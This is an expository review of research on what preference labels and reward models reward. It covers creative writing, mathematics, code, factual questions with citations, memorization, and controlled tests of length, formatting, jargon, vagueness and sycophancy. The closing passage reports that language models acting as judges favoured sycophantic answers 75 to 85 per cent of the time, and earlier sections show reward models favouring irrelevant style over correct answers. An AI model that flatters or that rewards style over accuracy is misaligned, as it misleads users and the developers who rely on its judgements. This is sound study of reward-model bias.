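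On personal advice, raters seem to reward warmth more than acceptance of the user's account. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 advice requests, two thirds of them from PRISM and the rest from UltraFeedback and LMSYS. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A dataset that rewards only comforting someone after an argument is less worrying than one that also rewards agreeing that the other person was to blame.

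### Stories that readers upvote

On Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, people post stories in response to a shared prompt and readers vote on them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) turned these votes into preference pairs. They paired two stories only if both had at least ten upvotes and the later one had clearly more. The more popular story was the longer one in 65 per cent of these pairs. To remove this advantage, they dropped pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

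A reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama picked the more popular story 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without special training. The test was balanced for length, so Reddit readers must share some other preferences. A smaller reward model trained on pairs that were not balanced for length levelled off at 70 per cent accuracy and strongly favoured longer stories.

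Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a good punchline or clever wordplay, while many losing stories felt dry or had confusing plots. The losing stories did not typically have grammatical mistakes.

The reward model was less successful with stories written by language models. The group generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The crowdworkers preferred the high-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the low-scoring one 41 per cent, a narrow margin for the two extremes of 64 stories. Either the stories were much alike, or Reddit votes are only a rough guide to what these crowdworkers enjoyed.

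### What written criteria miss

Developers who use AI feedback often give the judging model written criteria, as Cui and colleagues did for UltraFeedback. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of readers' taste such criteria can capture. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction.

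Researchers used several automated methods to generate criteria for the stories on r/WritingPrompts, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. A language model scored every story on each criterion. The researchers trained one predictor of upvotes on those scores and another on the stories themselves.

The first predictor had an AUC of 0.607 with eight written criteria and 0.665 with 144, where 0.5 is guessing. The group estimates that further criteria would add almost nothing. The predictor trained on the stories reached 0.79. The written criteria therefore achieved about 57 per cent (0.165 / 0.29) of that predictor's improvement over guessing.

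Some of what the criteria miss had nothing to do with writing quality. When Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of 70 irrelevant cues, the AUC of the predictor trained on the text fell by 0.05. After this correction, they still estimated the share that the criteria miss at 34 to 43 per cent. When the two predictors chose different stories for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the text predictor's choice about one and a half times as often as it was the other predictor's.

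Two people looked at texts from several fields that the criteria had underrated, and noticed clear writing, twists and novelty. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define for a language model. But when experts had chosen stories for best-of lists, the criteria predicted their choices as well as the full text did. AI feedback based on written criteria may therefore reproduce an editor's choices better than a crowd's.

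### Expert and general readers

Readers with different training can also prefer opposite things. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment with 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared passages by human writers with passages by models prompted with examples. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. General readers favoured the AI passages for writing quality, choosing them 50 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

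*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split between experts and general readers. Experts chose human writing over AI writing 82.7 per cent of the time, about 39 points more often than general readers. After researchers fine-tuned the models on particular authors' books, both groups preferred the AI writing, and the difference between them shrank to about 7 points. One possible reason is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts disliked.

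The two groups leaned in opposite directions on the same task, which is good evidence that raters want different things. It's less clear how much general readers differ from one another. In the larger experiment, their agreement on writing quality was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. They may have had varied tastes or may have chosen carelessly. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports the first explanation to some extent, since it identifies two main types of reader, one of which consists largely of lay readers and values rich language and readability.

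### How reward models judge writing

Reward models trained on general preference data do poorly at matching expert taste. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, collected 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, from poems and fiction to advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic check removed those with serious errors. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The group kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the two texts didn't differ too much in length.

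Four conventional reward models, which output a single score, chose the annotators' favourite in 52.7 per cent of cases on average. Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 per cent. One of the four reward models was built for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Two of the four have almost identical results in English, possibly because of a copying error, but leaving out either set raises the average only to 53.5 per cent.

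RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, scored 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese. Two other reward models that reason first scored between 50 and 63 per cent, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its success. On LitBench, training a model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy.

Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, for instance, conventional reward models scored between 18 and 82 per cent. But nearly all of these scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only about 11 pairs. With so few pairs, much of that variation could be chance.

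The contrast with LitBench's 78 per cent doesn't prove that experts' taste is harder to learn, because Fein and colleagues trained their reward model on votes from the same forum as their test data, while Ying's group used existing models on a new task. A fairer test would be to train one reward model on expert choices and another on readers' votes, then try both on each kind of label.

People want different styles for different purposes, so a single idea of good writing would be inadequate in any case. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt when the prompt makes the desired style clear. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in qualities such as formality and detail, then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, casual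 one with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

On writing tasks, the reward model with the best overall accuracy gave the higher score to the response that matched the preference in the user's prompt in 67.7 per cent of pairs. Language models decided which response matched, so the test doesn't measure which styles readers prefer. It does suggest that even a strong reward model often misses a preference made clear in the prompt.

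## What the labels favour in mathematics, code and factual questions

A program can check whether a mathematics solution ends in the right number or whether code passes its tests, regardless of style. Researchers can therefore separate correctness from presentation, for example by making a correct solution longer without changing its answer and seeing whether it still beats a wrong one. The correct solution should usually win at either length if labels measure quality with some error, but lengthening it should change many of the results if labels reward length and presentation.

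Many tests of this kind use reward models, which are indirect evidence about the labels because they also inherit tendencies from the language models they were trained from.

### Correct answers at two lengths

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran this test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and the same final answer, raising its average length to 477 words.

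The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The incorrect solution is the same in both columns.

| Reward model | Correct solution at ordinary length | Correct solution made longer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
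| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen AI, Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones only when the correct solution was also longer. Yet when Cui and colleagues tested it on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, it matched 67.6 per cent of the crowdworkers' choices. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices fairly well without being able to recognise a correct answer in mathematics. The OpenAssistant model's training data included WebGPT, the dataset on which Singhal and colleagues found that nearly all of the reward gain came from length.

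The experiment had no long incorrect solutions, so it doesn't directly show how often reward models prefer them to short correct ones. A reward model that gains 34 points when the correct solution is longer would presumably do very badly if the incorrect one were longer.

The four newer reward models tend to favour shorter solutions. Their developers chose training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected. These models preferred the incorrect solution on 15 to 25 per cent of problems when the two solutions were about equally long, and on 29 to 44 per cent when the correct one was much longer. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since a rewrite can introduce a mistake into the working, and 477 words on a school sum are tedious to read. But a correct solution is still more useful to someone who needs the answer, even if it is tedious.

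Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of length from inside the reward models. They averaged each model's internal representation of the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the ordinary ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p. They then removed the part of every response's representation h that lay along it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

With this change, the Allen AI model's accuracy on the longer solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy at ordinary length stayed almost the same. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on the longer solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, so its apparent skill had come almost entirely from length.

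Hedging affected some reward models even more than length did. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answers in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The reward models then scored the hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 25 to 47 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Averaged over four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, hedging lowered accuracy by about 23 points.

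The reward models also sometimes favoured wrong answers that the user had suggested. In another test, the group kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, then changed the user's message to suggest a wrong answer. The models scored the response that agreed with the user higher in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. A developer who uses a reward model to judge mathematics may therefore get different scores for the same solution depending on its length, its tone and what the user believes.

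### When one model writes every chosen answer

The pairs can also contain artefacts even when the chosen answers are mostly correct. In about half of Dolci, the chosen response comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this way of making pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the prompts from a preference dataset built for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Most of the prompts concern mathematics, code and following instructions. The original responses came from many models, and an AI judge had ranked them. Curci and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from a single fixed pair of models at a time, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen.

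| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Chosen is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | The same models | 55% | +64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | +510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | +524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | +723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

In the OLMo pairs, chosen and rejected responses are almost equal in length, but formatting still helps predict which is which. For GSM8K problems, the researchers recorded 11 features of each response other than length, such as bold text, numbered lists and whether the final answer sits in a LaTeX box. A logistic regression on these features separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83 for one of the OLMo pairs and 1.00 for another pair of models, included as an extreme case. In the extreme case, a reward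 model could match every label from these formatting features alone.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses a feature with probability p₁, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses it with probability p₂. A rule that picks the response with the feature, and guesses if both or neither have it, matches this share of the labels:

p₁(1 − p₂) + ½[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₂)

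If the larger model puts 90 per cent of its answers in a box and the smaller one 30 per cent, the rule matches 80 per cent of the labels. By the same formula, if the larger model gets 90 per cent of the problems right and the smaller one 50 per cent, correctness matches 70 per cent. The box would then predict the label better than correctness would, and collecting more pairs from the same two models would not change that.

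When a dataset compares many models, the one that uses boxes more often is sometimes the better of the two and sometimes the worse, so the advantage partly cancels out. But averages over a whole dataset can hide the problem. If the larger model uses boxes 60 percentage points more often in mathematics and 60 points less often in code, the average difference over an equal mixture is zero. A reward model can still match 80 per cent of the labels in each domain, because it can use the prompt to identify the domain.

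Curci and colleagues argue that the expected answer format does not justify rewarding a box, because if the task required one, both models should have used it, and it would not distinguish their responses.

They then trained several small models with DPO. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is for a dataset with responses from nine models, which the researchers ranked by benchmark scores without an AI judge.

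| Model trained | Accuracy before | Original data | Single pairs, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 51.9% | +6.3 | +0.5 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 53.4% | +3.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.5% | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 48.5% | +1.7 | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | −0.1 | −0.3 | +1.5 |

Single-pair data did much worse than the original data for the two smallest models, but slightly better for Gemma. The result is more consistent across all seven benchmarks used for the last four models, where the original data raised average scores by 0.5 to 3.8 points and the single pairs by 0.1 to 0.8. The policies still learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much better in the single-pair data than in the original, which suggests they were learning something other than how to solve the problems.

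The original data also had a judge that could reject wrong answers, so formatting may not be the whole explanation. The nine-model dataset, which was meant to isolate the effect of variety, gave three of the four models a higher overall average than single pairs did, mainly by improving instruction-following. On GSM8K it helped two models and hurt two, so variety alone doesn't explain the original data's advantage in mathematics. The judge may have mattered more.

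### Arena votes and verified answers

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a way to compare people's votes with correctness in the same domains. Their Preference Proxy Evaluations consist of two collections. The first has 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 of the leading models of the time. The second has 2,555 benchmark prompts, each with 32 answers from one of four models. The researchers used an automatic check to mark every answer right or wrong, then paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model.

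They tested many reward models and AI judges on both collections, along with a rule that always picks the longer response. The table shows how often that rule picked the response the voters preferred and how often it picked the correct one.

| Domain | Votes matched by picking the longer response | Correct answers found the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.5% | 50% |
| Code | 61.4% | 31% |
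| Following instructions | 57.1% | 52% |
| General knowledge | – | 48% |
| Graduate-level science | – | 48% |

In mathematics, longer answers won somewhat more votes than shorter ones but were right no more often. The gap between votes and correctness is far larger in code. Visitors chose the longer response in 61 per cent of decisive votes, but on the benchmark the shorter of two programs was the correct one 69 per cent of the time.

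This doesn't prove that visitors voted for broken code. The two collections have different prompts, and the votes compare responses from different models, so the longer response may come from the better model. The benchmark consists of small programming exercises, where a long answer may be a sign that the model went wrong. Someone who asks for a whole web page has more reason to want a long answer.

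Nine reward models and three AI judges, each judge with two different prompts, appear in both sets of results. Across these 15 cases, the correlation between matching the votes and finding the right answer is about 0.7 for mathematics and about zero for code. These estimates are rough because there are so few cases, but individual results for code are consistent with them. OffsetBias, the reward model that was best at finding correct code, did so 74 per cent of the time but matched only 59.8 per cent of code votes, fewer than the length rule did. InternLM2-7B matched 63.5 per cent of the votes but found the correct code only 44 per cent of the time.

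The view that labels measure quality with some error holds best for mathematics. A panel of AI judges matched 73.6 per cent of the mathematics votes, compared with 68.6 per cent of votes overall, which suggests that voters apply a more consistent standard in mathematics. Frick and colleagues also trained policies with nine reward models and put the policies on Arena. Of the five correctness benchmarks, the one for mathematics best predicted which policies visitors would like.

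The domains may differ because people can check some answers more easily than others. A visitor who asks a mathematics question often already knows the answer or can compare the final numbers. Checking code requires running it, and many visitors probably vote after only reading it.

### Code that works and code that reads well

Specialist raters should judge code better than anonymous visitors do. Wang and colleagues required raters to have software engineering experience for the code part of HelpSteer3-Preference and a relevant degree for the science and mathematics part. They trained a separate reward model on each part, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

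They tested these on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones in chat, safety, mathematics and code. In the chat pairs, GPT-4o wrote the correct responses, and the benchmark's makers inserted errors to create the incorrect ones, sometimes by changing only one word. The code problems come from HumanEvalPack, an existing set of programming tasks. Each response comes in short, long and formatted versions, so the longer or more formatted response is correct in some comparisons and incorrect in others. A second test, JudgeBench, includes programming problems on which only correctness counts. Guessing would score 50 per cent in every column of the table.

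| Part used for training | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | Style favours the correct response | Style favours the incorrect response | JudgeBench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 79.8% | 63.1% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 79.9% | 68.5% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| Code | 71.4% | 65.5% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| Languages other than English | 82.4% | 66.8% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 59.5% |

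The reward model trained on code depended most on style. It nearly always preferred the correct response when that response was also longer or better formatted, but did no better than chance when the incorrect one was. Both results cover all of RM-Bench, including chat and safety, so this reliance on style extended well beyond code.

Much of this preference was intentional. Nvidia told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and programmers have good reason to want both. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor scores, because the benchmark solutions often lack comments. The labels may therefore accurately record what raters were supposed to reward and still train a reward model that can't recognise a bug. Code-Preference-Pairs poses a similar problem, because its chosen versions often have more comments.

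The science and mathematics part produced a better judge of code than the code part did, with only about half as many samples. The differences are small. The JudgeBench scores are consistent with a set of 42 problems, and if so, the two judges differ by five answers. On RM-Bench they are only three points apart. Still, labels from code specialists gave no visible advantage in judging whether code is correct.

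Tests of mathematical judgement can also have artefacts. In RewardBench, the correct solutions have the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones have it under a heading, so a reward model could pass by recognising the layout.

For problems like these, developers can skip preference labels and reward the policy directly when a checker accepts its answer. Wang and colleagues note that many developers now do this for mathematics, logic and competitive programming. A checker's result doesn't depend on formatting, but it also doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear, so preference labels still influence how a model presents its solutions.

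### Factual questions

Factual claims are harder to check than arithmetic, and how much a dataset rewards accuracy depends on whether the rater has the correct answer. UltraFeedback's prompts come from six sources, which differ in whether the rater has it.

| Source | Kind of prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | All that were available for training |
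| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | All that were available for training |
| FLAN | Academic language tasks | 3,000 on reasoning, plus ten from each of many other tasks |
| ShareGPT | Users' conversations with ChatGPT | 20,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations written by language models | 10,000 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model has made harder | 10,000 |

The first three sources supply about 24,000 of the 63,967 prompts. Cui and colleagues used TruthfulQA and FLAN to assess honesty because both have reference answers, and a rater who knows the answer can judge whether a response is as confident as it should be. The other 40,000 prompts come from sources chosen for helpfulness and instruction-following. When one of these prompts contains a factual question, the label depends largely on GPT-4's own knowledge.

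FalseQA instead tests whether a model corrects a false premise. If a user asks why whales lay eggs, a good response has to say that they don't. UltraFeedback's labels on these prompts probably reward such corrections more than Arena votes would, given how differently GPT-4 Turbo and the voters treated corrections in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

UltraFeedback's usual reward is the average of four scores, so an accurate answer can get a lower reward than an inaccurate one even when the rater spots every mistake. Suppose a short, accurate answer gets 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty, 4 for following instructions and 3 for helpfulness, for an average of 4.25. A fuller answer with one false claim might get 3 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else, which averages 4.5 and makes it the chosen response. Such cases should be a minority, because truthfulness and instruction-following scores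 usually rise and fall together, but they are the ones in which accuracy and presentation conflict.

The way the responses were produced may have introduced another artefact. Cui and colleagues gave each model a hidden instruction, such as a principle about truthfulness or helpfulness, and chose the set of instructions to suit the source of the prompt. Two responses to the same question could therefore differ because of their instructions as well as their models. GPT-4 may then have favoured a response for the tone its instruction produced, and that tone would vary with the kind of question.

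In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,650 votes on models that search the web before answering. They added features of the responses to a Bradley-Terry model to see which ones predicted the winner. Longer responses were more likely to win (coefficient 0.334), but the effect was weaker on simple factual lookups (0.156). People who ask for a date or a name seem to have less use for extra text, which fits the argument that length helps when it adds information.

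Voters also favoured replies with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers took about 800 conversations, used a language model to match each claim with its cited page, and judged whether the page supported the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters favoured irrelevant citations much as Anthropic's crowdworkers had often preferred replies with broken web links.

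These are correlations, and a response with many citations probably makes more claims, so voters may have liked some of the claims themselves. Responses that cited technology sites, blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected responses, they found that Wikipedia was often too broad for the question or out of date, as with a query about recent sports news. Voters may therefore have been judging quality, at least in part, when they rejected responses that cited it.

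In a further experiment, the group entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so that visitors couldn't tell which version had searched the web. Over 544 comparisons of all kinds, the two versions did about equally well. On factual lookups, visitors preferred the version with search by a statistically significant margin. Its answers tended to contain more exact dates, figures and names, though this difference was not significant. Visitors may have recognised better information, or rewarded the appearance of precision, as they seem to do with irrelevant links. Replacing a few of the dates and figures with false ones and asking new visitors to vote would help to distinguish these explanations.

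## Whether reward models copy or magnify the artefacts

Raters reward length in some domains and penalise it in others, but developers usually train one reward model on all of them together. Suppose longer answers win 70 per cent of pairs in requests for advice and 40 per cent in factual lookups, and that advice makes up 80 per cent of the data. Over the whole dataset, longer answers win this often:

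0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

A reward model whose only input is which response is longer will then favour longer responses on factual lookups too, where raters prefer shorter ones. Lookups would have to make up two thirds of the data before the model stopped doing this.

Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem. Always picking the longer answer matches 64 per cent of the labels, while picking the longer one for advice and the shorter one for lookups matches 68 per cent. The difference is 4 points over the whole dataset but 20 points on lookups.

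The calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the two domains. A real reward model receives the prompt and the response, so it could copy the pattern and predict that longer answers win 70 per cent of the time for advice and 40 per cent for lookups. It could also magnify the pattern, for example by predicting 90 per cent for advice, or carry the preference for length into lookups, where the labels don't support it.

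Magnifying is the hardest of these to establish, because a reward model turns a divided vote into a fixed ranking. If raters choose the longer of two answers that differ only in length 70 per cent of the time, a reward model that copies this preference exactly scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, and so ranks it first every time. A researcher who compared the model's choices with the raters' would find 100 per cent against 70 and might think the model had magnified the preference, although its predicted probability was correct. The distinction matters less to a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several drafts, because the longest draft wins, other things being equal, whether the model copies the preference or magnifies it.

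Experiments have shown copying and carrying over fairly clearly. Most of the evidence for magnifying counts choices, so copying could explain much of it.

### How far reward models use the prompt

*RRM* (2024), from Google DeepMind and two universities, reports that standard training fails to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artefacts that don't, such as length and format. Adding training examples designed to remove those artefacts raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the problem statement hardly changed the scores of reasoning answers, while altering the numbers or disrupting the steps changed them considerably.

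Other evidence shows that reward models do use the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses under their own prompts and under unrelated ones. A response scored higher with its original prompt 94 to 97 per cent of the time. If a prompt raised or lowered every response's score by the same amount, the original prompt would give the higher score only about half the time, so the scores must depend on whether the response fits the prompt. This is compatible with the result on deleted problems. A worked solution usually makes clear what the problem was, so deleting the problem removes little information, while a wrong prompt contradicts the response.

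Recognising an off-topic answer is easier than knowing that a factual lookup calls for a short one. The benchmark by Zhou and Li comes closer to testing the harder skill, because the four responses to each task suit different prompts. The tersest responses average 528 tokens and the most verbose 1,117. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it would be right on half the pairs and put the right response first for one prompt in four.

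| Model and measure | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8 billion), pairs in the right order | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Tülu 3 reward model, pairs in the right order | 65.1% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Tülu 3 DPO policy, pairs in the right order | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Skywork-V2, right response ranked first of four | 56.1% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 53.4% |
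| Skywork-V2, same ranking for three wordings of a prompt | 61.2% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 56.6% |

The Skywork model ranked 70 per cent of pairs correctly on average. Each pair of responses appears with prompts that suit one and prompts that suit the other, so the model must have changed its ranking to suit the prompt on about 40 per cent of pairs, or slightly more if it sometimes changed it the wrong way. It scored the same response higher on up to 60 per cent of pairs, whichever style the user asked for. By the same calculation, the Tülu 3 reward model changed its ranking on about 25 per cent of pairs and the DPO policy, used as a reward model, on about 11 per cent.

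Some of this switching does not reflect what the user wanted. When the same request was worded three ways, the Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order only 58 per cent of the time. An older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored almost exactly at chance, but its ranking changed with nearly every rewording. A model that ignored the prompt would have kept the same ranking, so a technical fault seems more likely.

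Reasoning was the hardest domain for conventional reward models. Zhou and Li suggest that this is because derivations leave less room for stylistic differences. They checked that the mathematics and code were correct in every version, so only style varied. The safety prompts are harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and the researchers removed all refusals, so the safety column doesn't show how reward models treat refusals of harmful requests. The benchmark is also easier than the opening example in one respect, because its prompts make the desired style fairly clear, while in an ordinary dataset a reward model has to infer from the kind of question that raters will dislike a long answer.

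### What reward models memorize

A reward model can also fit a dataset's labels by memorizing individual pairs. To measure this, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on PRISM and another 25 on the English part of Community Alignment, each on a different subset of the data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 of its dataset's 25 models. They kept all of a rater's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn the rater's tastes from one pair and apply them to another in the test.

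They then calculated each pair's counterfactual memorization, where P is the probability that a model gives to the rater's actual choice:

Memorization = average P among models trained on the pair − average P among the other models

If models trained on a pair give the rater's choice a probability of 0.95 and models not trained on it give 0.35, the score is 0.60, and the trained models had to memorize the label. If the models not trained on it give 0.90, the score is only 0.05, because general rules already predict the choice.

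To find out which pairs the models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated each response with 84 features. These cover emotions, politeness, length and complexity, types of speech act, sycophancy, and behaviours such as refusing or adding a disclaimer. The researchers also added information from the datasets, such as which model wrote a response and who rated it. They trained a small neural network to predict the two averages from these features, then estimated each feature's contribution using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The table gives the average contribution of the main groups of features.

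| Features | PRISM, trained pairs | PRISM, held-out pairs | Community Alignment, trained | Community Alignment, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| How clearly people preferred one response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
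| The rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

In PRISM, which chatbot wrote a response mattered most. The reward models had no labels showing which of the 21 chatbots had written each response, so they must have detected the chatbots' styles. Their ranking of the 21 was close to the participants' own, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order. The reward models were copying a real preference, since people did prefer those chatbots. But favouring a popular chatbot's style leads to the wrong prediction when that chatbot gives the worse answer, and predictions for held-out pairs of that kind were much less accurate. In broader tests, Fein and colleagues found that the style of particular models explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in reward rankings on average, though 4 to 16 per cent for some individual models.

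One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so the reward models couldn't predict choices by recognizing a model's style. On this dataset, they had the most trouble predicting the choices of raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters came from a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues added to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models memorized an artefact of how the dataset was built.

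But careless labels would produce the same result. A model can memorize random choices even though it can't predict them, so they also get high memorization scores. The second-wave raters may have chosen less carefully, or they may have wanted different things from the majority.

Length and complexity influenced the reward models' predictions at least twice as much on held-out pairs as on pairs they were trained on. The models tended to predict that the longer response would win and had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorization often had very short chosen responses, some of only one word. The models similarly predicted that a response that complied with the request would beat one that didn't, and had to memorize the cases where raters preferred a refusal. But when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, predictions on held-out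 pairs got worse, so the models didn't favour such responses by default.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe the models' reliance on length and compliance as overgeneralization. But any model would rely more on general rules for a pair it hasn't seen, because it can't have memorized the label. Showing that the models overrated length would require comparing how often they predicted that the longer response would win on held-out pairs with how often it did.

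The reward models also fitted pairs with a clear winner most closely, although memorizing the hard cases would have been more useful. In PRISM this is partly because the training formula set a larger target score gap when the participant's two ratings were further apart. The models trained on their data three times, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after the first pass, so they probably memorized more than usual. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model instead of the 1-billion-parameter one gave similar results.

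### Features varied one at a time

Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. In the jargon set, for example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared each pair, as did four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data.

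The models preferred the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. To see whether these preferences came from the labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it was the chosen response 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

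The rise from 65.5 to 89.5 per cent need not be magnification, because people preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models scored them higher. In ordinary pairs, other differences sometimes outweigh the format. With those differences mostly removed, people chose the structured answer nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues' work on formatting lacked this controlled test of human raters. The result suggests that people like lists for their own sake, at least in answers to short questions from Chatbot Arena.

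For jargon, by contrast, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority human preference on more than half of the pairs, and people favoured jargon less in these pairs than in the training labels. One likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, whereas GPT-4o's rewrites added the terms without the expertise. That gave people less reason to choose the rewrites, but the reward models kept rewarding the terms, even though they were no longer the mildly useful signal they had been in ordinary answers.

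The models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, and preferred vague answers much more often than people did. Here the training labels are a less likely source of the disagreement, because vagueness had about the same relationship to them as to people's choices in the controlled pairs. The vague answers make many general claims instead of a few specific ones, so the reward models may have treated them as more complete.

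Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. A reward model that only turned people's majority preferences into fixed rankings would lean the same way as people, so this difference needs another explanation. The disagreement rates are less reliable because people could call a tie, which counted as not preferring the exaggerated version. If the reward model picked that version, it was counted as disagreeing with people even when they had no preference.

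General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85 per cent of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Datasets with AI feedback may therefore contain a preference for flattery that their makers would not find by studying human raters.

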